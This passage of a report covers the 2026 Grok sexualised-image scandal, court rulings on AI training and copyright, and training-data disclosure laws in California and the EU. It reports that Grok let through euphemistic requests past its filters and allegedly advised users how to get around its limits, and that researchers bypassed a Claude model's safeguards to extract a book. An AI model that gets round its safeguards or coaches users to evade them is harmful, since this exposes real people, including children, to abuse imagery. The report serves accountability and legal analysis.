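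The European Commission had still not decided its case in early December 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Ofcom's investigation also continued into the autumn, and Ofcom (2026) published an update in October.

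Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws. They allege that the companies left out standard safeguards to attract users and misled the public about later fixes. They also claim that Grok can still make non-consensual sexual images and advises users on how to get around its limits, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The company replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. That reply is hard to reconcile with AI Forensics' finding that plain requests were enough to produce the images.

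### What caused the harm

For the pictures on X, the user supplied the most sensitive part, a photograph of a real person. The model could alter that photograph without having been trained on images of her, by combining it with general patterns of how bodies and bikinis look, which it could learn from lawful holiday and fashion photographs. Removing every illegal image from the training data would therefore not have prevented these pictures.

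Plaintiffs in a January 2026 class action partly blame the training data. They allege that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not use standard filtering to remove sexual and abusive content, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Such filtering might have reduced full nudity in images from Grok's app and website. It would have done less to reduce images of people in swimwear, unless xAI had also removed ordinary beach photographs from the training data.

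The speed of Grok's improvement in January is the best evidence that safeguards were the main problem. Two weeks is too short to pretrain a large model again, so xAI probably changed its filters or Grok's standing instructions. Some of the improvement may have come from X restricting the feature to paying users, who may make different requests.

According to a later complaint against xAI, Grok rejected requests whose intent was clear from the wording but let through indirect or euphemistic ones. A filter that compared the uploaded photograph with the generated image could have detected missing clothes however the request was worded.

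Several product decisions made the harm worse. xAI let people edit strangers' photographs and published the results by default where the people depicted and their followers could see them. Virginia quotes instructions for Grok to "assume good intent", which also said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. If Virginia is right, xAI chose to leave out safeguards. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The newsletter Indicator mentions a CNN report that Musk complained about restrictions on Grok's image tools at a meeting shortly before the surge.

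Another class action involves both Grok and an open-weight model. The law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) filed it in March on behalf of everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs Grok had turned into sexualised images. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also sued Stability AI in July. One new plaintiff, a minor, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her at age 11. As on X, the child's likeness came from a photograph the user supplied.

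The plaintiffs suing Stability AI allege that it trained Stable Diffusion on a dataset containing explicit material, released it without adequate safeguards, and later added restrictions but relaxed them after users complained. What a model learns in training matters more for an open-weight model like Stable Diffusion than for Grok, because anyone who downloads the model can remove a separate filter but cannot easily remove what the model learned. The experiments on filtered image models suggest that cleaner data would have reduced the risk without eliminating it.

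### The claim that xAI trained on abuse images

On 26 August 2026, a survivor of childhood sexual abuse filed a proposed class action against xAI in federal court in San Jose. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse, that Grok generated new ones, and that xAI used Grok's outputs as further training data (Daily Journal, *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*, 2026). xAI did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment (*Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train deepfake capabilities*). In January, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, but he did not address its training data in that remark.

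Grok's terms of service reserve xAI's right to train on anything posted on X, but they don't specify which posts it used or what it filtered out. They are therefore weaker evidence than they may seem for the reported argument that abuse images on X probably entered the training data.

A plaintiff says that known fingerprints of her images have turned up in deepfakes made by xAI's Grok. A newly generated picture could match only a perceptual fingerprint. It would do so either because the model had memorised the original or because a user had uploaded it and asked for a small change. xAI's training records and its logs of users' requests could help show which happened.

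If xAI did reuse Grok's outputs for training, the origins of its training images would be harder to trace. Suppose a user copies a photograph from a woman's profile, Grok alters it, and xAI adds the result to a training corpus. The recorded source may be only Grok's account on X. Unless the record links the output to the request, it omits her name, the original photograph and her lack of consent. A model trained on the picture may later produce a similar one, which enters the next corpus with Grok again listed as its source.

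Hash matching would probably miss AI-generated images of child sexual abuse because they are new. Investigators might also be unable to tell whether an image records actual abuse, alters an innocent photograph of a real child, or shows a child who does not exist.

The amount of such material could be substantial. In CCDH's sample, 0.5% of Grok's images were sexualised pictures of children, a share more than 12,000 times LAION's estimate for known abuse images in its dataset. The two categories differ, and some of the pictures CCDH counted may be legal, but unfiltered posts from those days would be a bad source of training data. Unlike a developer that relies on web crawls, xAI can record each request, uploaded photograph and output together.

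### How cases reach child-protection bodies

In the United States, companies report suspected abuse material to NCMEC, and police send it files from their investigations. The plaintiff in the August case says the police files include hundreds of thousands showing her abuse. An FBI programme still notifies her when images of it surface. In Europe, people can also report material to hotlines. AI Forensics passed suspected images of minors from Grok to French regulators and to Point de Contact, an organisation whose reports have special status under the Digital Services Act.

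NCMEC's figures are a poor measure of how much abuse imagery people make with AI, because most of its AI-related reports in 2025 came from Amazon's scans of training data. Excluding Amazon's reports, about 105,000 from the first half of that year might concern generated images. Even an accurate count of reports would not show how many images or children were involved, since one offender can make thousands of pictures of one child.

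### What incident reports cannot show

Most incident reports describe harmful outputs without giving the total number of outputs or requests. *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, covers 1,625 abusive requests to Grok, 72% of them about women. This helps to show whom users targeted, but not what share of all requests were abusive. Researchers could sample posts from Grok's account at random because they were public. They could not do this for Grok's app and website, or for other companies' image generators, whose outputs are mostly private, so the counts don't show how Grok compares with its competitors.

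Outsiders cannot see the training data, so when a model produces a sexualised picture of a child, they can rarely tell whether it trained on abuse images or combined what it learned from lawful ones.

Summaries can introduce further errors. The AI-generated description in the OECD's incident database entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), calls all three million images non-consensual, which CCDH's method could not establish. Some news reports said that Grok had "admitted" to generating sexualised images of minors. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) explains that a user had prompted Grok to write the apology behind those reports. The apology was not a statement by xAI or independent evidence of what had happened.

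### New rules on making and removing images

On 2 December 2026, an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools and AI-generated child sexual abuse material took effect as part of the AI Act. The ban targets the tools themselves, whereas earlier EU rules mostly applied after someone had published an image. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X.

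Enforcement will be difficult beyond the large platforms. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images of them online at the time. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudification tool next to a politician's portrait or biography. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these sites and the misuse of open-weight models.

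The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. Britain has a 48-hour limit too, while EU law sets no fixed deadline, according to Shultz and colleagues.

The US law may not cover many of the pictures that Grok posted. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that lawyers typically interpret "intimate" to mean nude, and Indicator doubts that bikini pictures qualify. Victims also have to find the images before they can request removal. If a developer has already copied a picture into a training corpus, deleting the post does not delete that copy.

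## What court cases have established about training data and outputs

Copyright owners have sued developers over the copies they make for training and over the text and pictures their models produce. Such a lawsuit can raise four separate questions: whether the developer obtained the data lawfully, whether it may train on that data without permission, whether the finished model is itself a copy of the works, and whether an output infringes. A court answers only the questions that the parties put to it, and none of the five main rulings settles all four:

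| Case | Obtaining the data | Training | Model as a copy | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (US, 2025) | Pirated library unlawful, scanning of bought books lawful | Lawful | Assumed, not decided | None at issue |
| Kadrey v. Meta (US, 2025) | Judged together with training; claims about file sharing remain | Lawful on the evidence presented | Claim dismissed in 2023 | No substantial copying shown |
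| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (US, 2026) | Not at issue | Unlawful | Not at issue | Not at issue |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (England, 2025) | Not decided | Claim withdrawn | Not a copy | Copyright claim withdrawn; some trade mark infringement |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Germany, 2025) | Not decided | Not decided | A copy | Unlawful |

The American rulings depend on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Under the first factor, a use is "transformative" if it adds something new and serves a different purpose instead of replacing the original. Under the second, novels get more protection than computer code. Judges have no formula for combining the factors, and the defendant has the burden of proof.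 England and Germany instead have lists of specific exceptions, none as broad as fair use.

### Pirated and purchased books

Three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in the Northern District of California in August 2024. According to Judge William Alsup's fair use order in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the company downloaded more than seven million copies of books from shadow libraries in 2021 and 2022. Its sources were Books3, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 it bought millions of print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic kept the files from all these sources in a central library and copied selections from it to train its Claude models.

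Judge Alsup assessed each kind of copying separately. He ruled that scanning a purchased book was fair use, because the scan only replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic argued that it had needed the pirated copies for training, but it had kept some of them even after deciding never to train on them.

Judge Alsup's order in the Anthropic case does not settle whether a developer infringes copyright by pirating a book, training on it at once and then deleting it. Alsup wrote that pirating a book that is otherwise available is "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even then, but added that he did not need to decide the case on that rule. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), a post on the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the passage.

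Two days later, a judge in the same district treated downloading differently. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Ta-Nehisi Coates, had sued Meta over the books it used to train Llama. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Chhabria (2025) considered Meta's downloads from shadow libraries together with the training they were for, and found that the downloading was transformative because the training was.

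The Kadrey authors also allege that Meta downloaded the books with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users typically send pieces of a file to others while downloading it. Meta may therefore have distributed pirated books as well as copied them. An order in March 2026 also let the authors claim that Meta had enabled other people's copying, according to MLex, a legal news service. These claims don't depend on whether training is fair use. The court will not hear arguments on them until 25 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026).

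Two owners of adult films have brought similar claims against Meta, alleging that it downloaded and shared their films through BitTorrent to train generative models. *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (Lee, 2026) allowed the case to continue in June 2026. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to infringement, so the ruling is not evidence that Meta trained on the films.

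### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic and the Bartz authors agreed to settle in August 2025, before a trial. A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the deal in July 2026. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, before costs and fees. Both sides had good reasons to avoid a trial. American law sets a usual minimum of $750 per infringed work and a maximum of $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate, so Anthropic could have owed between about $360 million and $72 billion for these works. The authors could have lost and received nothing.

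The list of works is far shorter than the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded. Duplicates presumably explain part of the difference. The settlement also covers only books that have a standard identification number and whose owners registered them with the U.S. Copyright Office in time. Many authors had not registered their books, and they get nothing even if Anthropic downloaded them.

The settlement ends claims about Anthropic's past copying of the listed works. It does not cover Claude's outputs or anything the company did on or after 25 August 2025, so it is not a licence for future training. It also sets no legal precedent, so another developer that used LibGen can still argue that its own copying was fair use, although it now knows how much Anthropic paid to settle.

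Disputes over the money continue. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three appeals filed in August. Two came from law firms that want a share of the legal fees, and the third came from an author who objects, among other things, to the exclusion of unregistered books. Around 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits.

### Whether training is fair use

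Alsup and Chhabria both found that training a language model on books was highly transformative. Alsup reasoned that Anthropic had used the books to build a system that writes new text, much as a person reads to become a writer. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) quotes him as saying that the models learned from the works to "create something different" and not to replace them.

The judges disagreed about market dilution, the argument that a language model could harm the market for authors' work by flooding bookshops with competing romances or biographies, even if it never copied a sentence. Alsup rejected this as a reason to find training unfair, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition for authors. Chhabria took it much more seriously. The law firm Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025)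 reports Chhabria's view that the plaintiffs might very well have won if they had argued the point and supported it with evidence.

Meta won because the plaintiffs had presented no meaningful evidence of market dilution. According to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors Revenge*, Judge Chhabria wrote that the ruling "does not stand for the proposition" that Meta's training was lawful. Other authors could sue over the same model, present sales figures, and get a different result.

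The first American appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Anyone may copy court opinions for free, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short summaries of each legal point.

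In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), decided on 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use of them was not fair use. According to the opinion, the headnotes got into Ross's training data through about 25,000 memos that contractors wrote for the company. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractors based thousands of the questions on headnotes.

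The court stated that Ross's system "was not a generative AI". The system answered a lawyer's question by returning passages from existing opinions, without writing anything new. That weakens the comparison with Claude or Llama, because both California judges relied on a language model's ability to produce new text.

Other parts of the reasoning could apply to generative models. Ross argued that it only used the headnotes for training and never showed them to users. The court replied that training was an intermediate step towards a product with much the same purpose as Westlaw's, and called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). A chatbot that is trained on newspaper articles and answers questions about the news is arguably closer to Ross's search engine than a general chatbot trained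 on novels is.

Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, welcomed the ruling on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance (2026) criticised it in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, partly because of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. That rule might apply to a headnote that closely follows a judge's statement of the law.

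The ruling binds federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in California or New York, where many of the lawsuits against AI developers are. As of 5 November 2026, American courts had not settled whether developers may train AI on copyrighted work (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

### Whether the weights are a copy

American courts have hardly examined whether a model itself infringes copyright in the works it was trained on. In 2023, Judge Chhabria dismissed a claim that Llama was an unlawful adaptation of the plaintiffs' books. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge Alsup assumed in the plaintiffs' favour that Anthropic's models contained "compressed" copies of the books they had trained on, but still found the training to be fair use. On that reasoning, proving that a model's weights contain a book would not be enough to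 make the model illegal in the United States.

Two European courts reached opposite results within a week. In one case, Getty Images had sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, but it continued with a claim about importing the finished model. English law prohibits importing an "infringing copy", which includes an article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had happened in Britain.

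On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled against Getty on this point. She accepted that an "article" could be something intangible, such as a file of weights, but held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy because they had never contained a copy of Getty's photographs. Training on the photographs had changed the weights, but the trained weights held only learned patterns. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal.

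GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Its evidence was that ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models do not store individual texts and only reflect what they learned from their training data as a whole.

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI. It concluded that the lyrics were too long and distinctive for the matches in the models' outputs to be coincidence, so the models must have memorised them. The court treated this as copying even though the text existed only as numbers spread across the weights, because a user could make it perceptible again with a simple prompt. Germany's exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works in order to analyse them, could cover copies made while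 preparing a training corpus, but not lyrics that remained in the finished model. The judgment was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling.

The two courts considered different facts. Getty did not argue that the weights contained its photographs, so the English court did not have to test whether Stable Diffusion had memorised any. GEMA based its case on the claim that the model contained specific texts, and it had outputs to support this. A language model can also memorise a song far more exactly than an image model usually memorises a photograph. An English judge might find that a language model contains a copy if given evidence like GEMA's, and a German judge might reject a claim that relied only on a picture having been in the training data.

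Researchers' measurements support the Munich court's view of the facts for at least some works, since Llama 3.1 70B has memorised nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book. But the same model has memorised very little of most books tested, so the measurements do not support treating every work in a corpus as a copy in the weights. If courts follow the Munich approach, they will have to decide work by work whether a model contains a copy.

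Whether a model's weights count as a copy of the works it was trained on matters most for open-weight models. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can block an output. But if the weights are a copy, a company that publishes them distributes that copy with every download, even if no user extracts it.

### When an output infringes

The Munich court also held that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright in the lyrics. OpenAI argued that users were responsible because their prompts produced the text. The court disagreed, since the prompts were simple requests for the lyrics and OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the model. Under the ruling, responsibility is more open to dispute when a user works hard to get around a model's safeguards.

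Getty had less success with outputs. It withdrew its copyright claim about them after Stability AI blocked the prompts in question. Its remaining claim about outputs concerned the distorted Getty and iStock watermarks on some generated pictures. A watermark contains a brand name, so Getty could claim trade mark infringement without showing that any photograph had been copied. The judge found some infringement by older versions of Stable Diffusion, but called its scope extremely limited. She wanted evidence that people in Britain would see such watermarks in ordinary use, not just that experts could produce them, and there was no such evidence for the newer versions.

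Neither of the two California rulings on books involved infringing outputs. The plaintiffs in Bartz did not allege any, and Judge Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed filters between the model and its users. According to the evidence in Kadrey, Llama could not produce any meaningful portion of the plaintiffs' books. Both findings reflect what the parties had shown by mid-2025. Later that year, researchers bypassed a Claude model's safeguards and extracted almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book. Others have since estimated that Llama 3.1 70B memorised nearly a third of a book by Coates, one of the Kadrey plaintiffs, though users could not necessarily extract that much. These results do not reopen either case, but they could help future plaintiffs.

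Newspapers have made outputs central to their claims. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached examples of articles that GPT-4 had reproduced almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used manipulative prompts, some of which included parts of the articles. Researchers who measure memorisation also have to separate what a model memorised from what the prompt supplied, and their matched comparisons could help a court do the same. In April 2025 the judge allowed the main copyright claims to proceed.

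Film studios can show similarity more easily. Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. In their complaints, the studios placed generated pictures of characters such as Darth Vader beside the originals. Copyright can protect a character as well as a particular film still, so the studios don't have to find a training image that matches the output. The developer of a model trained only on licensed photographs could face the same claim if the model had learned the character from pictures of people in costume.

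### What lawsuits bring to light

An audit of a public dataset can show that it contains Books3, but not which companies trained on it or what they knew about its origin. A lawsuit can reveal both through discovery, when American courts can order each side to hand over documents and answer questions. In Bartz, the Northern District of California had internal messages showing that an Anthropic founder knew Books3 was pirated when he downloaded it. According to another message, the motive was to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying or licensing books. For legal reasons, Anthropic's staff later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books.

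The order also shows that developers can know what they have collected. Anthropic had downloaded catalogues with the LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror files, with fields for title, author and ISBN, and most of the filenames in Books3 identified the book. Its engineers consulted such information when they chose books for training. The company therefore knew the title, author and unauthorised source of these books, but did not have permission to copy them.

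Even so, the record had gaps. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet of the data mixtures used to train various models, then took it back in April 2025, and the two sides were still disputing this when Alsup ruled. He held the gaps against Anthropic, because a company that relies on fair use has to prove what it did. Courts can also keep evidence from the public. Some filings in the case stayed sealed until January 2026, and a settlement usually ends the search for more evidence.

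Discovery works poorly if a company's answers are incomplete. In September 2026, copyright plaintiffs told a federal judge in California that Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. A single monthly magazine publishes about 204 issues in that time. The judge said the likelihood of Meta having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge was expressing doubt during a hearing and did not find that Meta had withheld anything. Meta may have searched badly, or its records may not list magazines separately from the web pages and file collections they came in, in which case the court could not order Meta to hand over such a list because none exists.

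Plaintiffs also need some evidence to reach discovery. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites a case against Stability AI in which a judge let an artist's claim proceed in 2023, partly because a public search tool had found her work in the training data. That tool works only for datasets whose contents are public. In principle, a plaintiff needs to show only a reasonable possibility that the defendant had access to the work, but Mukherjee and Chang argue that in practice developers can call any resemblance a coincidence and demand proof that the work was in the corpus.

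Synthetic data makes such proof even harder. If a developer trains one model on pirated novels, removes obvious copies from that model's outputs, and trains a second model on the rest, the second model's training records could be complete and still contain no novels. Mukherjee and Chang propose that once a court has found the first model's training unlawful, it should presume that models derived mainly from its outputs are tainted too. The later developer could rebut this presumption by proving that its data had an independent and lawful source, or by rebuilding the model.

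The proposal would put the burden of proof on the side with better access to the evidence, but it goes further than existing rulings. Mukherjee and Chang would count a model as tainted if its developer trained it on pirated books, whereas Alsup ruled that the pirated library was unlawful but the training was fair use. The two acknowledge the legal scholar Mark Lemley's warning that such strict rules could penalise later products that copy nothing. A developer that bought synthetic data in good faith, with no record of which model produced it, could not prove that the data had a lawful source and might have to rebuild its model.

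## What developers disclose about training data under the law

California and the European Union now require developers to publish a summary of their training data. Lawsuits also reveal facts about training data, but only for one company at a time and usually years after it trained its model.

### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires anyone who develops a generative AI system for public use in the state, paid or free, to post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on their website. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the duty covers systems released since 1 January 2022 and substantial updates, including fine-tuning that materially changes a system. The law exempts systems used only for security, for operating aircraft, or by federal agencies for defence.

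The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law blog, lists the twelve items that the summary must cover. The table shows how xAI (2025) dealt with each of them at the end of a longer document about catastrophic risks:

| Required item | xAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public internet data, and data from third parties, users, contractors and xAI itself |
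| How the datasets further the system's purpose | They help xAI build "maximally truth-seeking" models |
| Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | "Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data points | The list of sources again, with a list of training methods |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain | Public-domain data, and data xAI "has the necessary rights to use" |
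| Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | Yes, some |
| Whether they include personal information | They "may incidentally" include it |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | They "may incidentally" include it |
| Any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | Yes, to prepare data for each kind of training |
| When the developer collected the data | At various times since March 2023, and still ongoing |
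| When it first used the datasets | The month in which training began for each of eight models |
| Whether it used synthetic data | Yes |

xAI avoids the question about copyright. Whether it has the "necessary rights" to copyrighted web pages depends largely on fair use, which American courts have not settled. Its answer about size could describe datasets that differ more than tenfold.

None of the twelve items concerns harmful or illegal content, and a developer can answer the item on data cleaning without naming anything it removed. xAI's summary does not mention images, although xAI published it the same week Grok began posting large numbers of sexualised pictures on X.

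Other large developers were also brief. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe OpenAI's summary as short, with high-level descriptions such as "publicly available data" and data from partners, users and human trainers. Google posted one statement for all its generative AI, from advertising to YouTube and Gemini. Google was more candid than xAI about rights, acknowledging that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal or consumer information. Anthropic's summary was the most detailed and tried to cover every item. Even so, Shen and colleagues judged that none of these summaries was specific enough to guarantee protection of copyright or personal data.

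### The European form

The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of the training data for each general-purpose model, meaning one that can serve many uses. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. Unlike California, the EU has a standard template for the summary, issued by the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who do not comply. Shen and colleagues put the maximum fine at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

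The form has three parts. In the first, the developer identifies the model and any earlier model it builds on, and selects a size range for each kind of data. The second covers data sources: public datasets, licensed data, other private data, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and any other sources. In the third, the developer describes how it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content.

xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) appeared on 8 July, six days before the model's planned European release. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) updated it on 12 August, under the company's new name, to add Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of the same model. Some answers became more specific:

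| Subject | 8 July | 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | None named | None named |
| Most relevant web domains | Types of site, such as patent databases | Types of site, and X |
| Social media images | Platform not named | From X |
| Models that generated synthetic data | "Including Grok" | "Including Grok 4.3", and other unnamed models |
| Sites known for piracy | Not mentioned | A US government list serves as "a signal" for exclusions |
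| Opt-outs | Respected, with X users as the example | X users, and web content marked as not for training |

The update came the same month the Commission gained the power to fine, but the release of Grok 4.6 is enough to explain a new version. The company was not more open in every respect. In July it gave "photographs" as an example of its training images, but in August it dropped the word, although images from X surely include many.

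In both versions, the company ticked the highest size band for every kind of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. In the field for large public datasets, it wrote only that it used material from the internet, so an outsider cannot tell whether Grok trained on a collection that researchers have audited, such as LAION-5B. For its other public datasets, the August version lists the collection dates as "not known".

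### What three readers could learn

An illustrator who posts drawings on X and on her own website can learn from the August summary that Grok's training data included visual art and images from X, and that the company's crawler gathered web pages between January 2024 and June 2026. She can also find out that X users can opt out of training, and get the crawler's name, which she needs to block it from her site. The summary does not show whether Grok trained on any particular drawing. Popular AI notes that AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

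A safety researcher could find some leads in the same document. The crawling period includes January 2026, when Grok's account on X was posting millions of sexualised images. The company states that it screens for illegal content with filters, keyword rules and classifiers, but many of those images may have been legal, and it does not state whether it excluded Grok's own posts. It does not mention hash matching either, but it may still have used it, because it presents its list of measures as examples. The document gives no error rates or number of items removed, so the researcher cannot judge how well the screening worked.

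The entry on synthetic data is more informative. If Grok 4.3 generated training data for a closely related model, hidden traits could pass to that model, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. A researcher who knows which model generated the data can at least test both for the same biases.

The fields on licences and users are the most useful to a deployer. Grok's developer reported licensing text and images directly from rightsholders, but not video or audio. It reported getting video and audio from other third parties, so the disclosure does not show that Grok's video training infringed anything. Still, a deployer who plans to sell generated video has a reason to ask for contractual protection. The developer also trains on people's conversations with Grok, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs, so a deployer should find out whether this applies to its customers.

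A deployer that fine-tunes a model may have to publish its own training data summary, because AB 2013 defines a developer as anyone who makes or "substantially modifies" a system. But Shen and colleagues interpret a late amendment as limiting this duty to the system's original developer, so the deployer should get legal advice.

### The three fallacies

Shen and colleagues, all at Stanford University, support transparency about training data but argue that lawmakers often require disclosures that cannot achieve their stated aims, for three reasons.

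Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for a mismatch between a law's purpose and the information it requires. AB 2013 and the EU summary mostly require descriptions of data. A customer can learn from a description that a model's data includes personal information, but a person who wants to know whether it includes her own name or artwork needs a lookup tool that gives a yes or no for a particular item. Shen and colleagues say no current policy requires such a tool. Checking whether the data represents the population fairly requires a large random sample or the full dataset.

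Lawmakers made AB 2013's disclosure requirements less specific after industry groups objected that the bill threatened trade secrets. They replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give dataset sizes as general ranges.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires of a company and what anyone can make it do. Supporters of AI disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels on food, but Shen and colleagues point out that US regulators barely police those labels. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration tested products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later abandoned such testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

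AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any agency or set its own penalties. California's attorney general can probably sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the state Justice Department has requested money for this work. Private plaintiffs would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, not because of the training itself. A candid summary could help copyright owners sue, so a developer may decide that a vague one is safer.

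Even accurate and well-enforced disclosures may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Customers may not understand the information, or may have no better product to switch to if every developer trains on as much of the internet as it can. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After a US law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting was less risky than omitting it. Similarly, the statement in AI summaries that datasets "may incidentally include" personal information is true whatever the datasets contain.

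Proposals to address these criticisms would give each law one clear aim, a standard format, a single website for all the summaries, and a named agency with enough staff and proportionate penalties. They would also aim disclosures at journalists, academics and non-profits, who can interpret them for everyone else. The EU already has a standard form and an enforcer, but the entries for Grok show that a company can fill in every important field and still name almost no sources.

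Scoring companies on their disclosures is another way to put pressure on them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which three members of the Stanford team helped create, includes ten indicators about data, such as whether a developer discloses the data's size, composition and any copyrighted or personal content. Scores make companies easy to compare, but Shen and colleagues object that the purpose of each indicator is unclear. A high score also does not show that a company's disclosures are true.

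### Whether outsiders can check a disclosure

A summary can be wrong in two ways: it may list data that the developer did not use, or leave out data that it did. If $D$ is the set of disclosed sources and $U$ the set of sources used, the standard measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|D \cap U|}{|D|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|D \cap U|}{|U|}$$

A developer that used 100 sources and truthfully listed 60 of them would have 100% precision and 60% recall. Recall matters more for copyright and safety, because a developer has little reason to invent sources but may want to hide some. Recall is also much harder to check, because an outsider has to guess which missing source to test for.

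Extraction can expose some omissions, such as a novel that a model recites at length, but failure to extract a text proves little.

Another approach is membership inference, which uses signals such as the probability a model gives a text to estimate whether the model trained on it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, show how this can fail. They played a dishonest developer who fine-tuned a small open-weight model on 7,000 real patient-doctor conversations from an online clinic but claimed to have used only synthetic conversations from ChatGPT.

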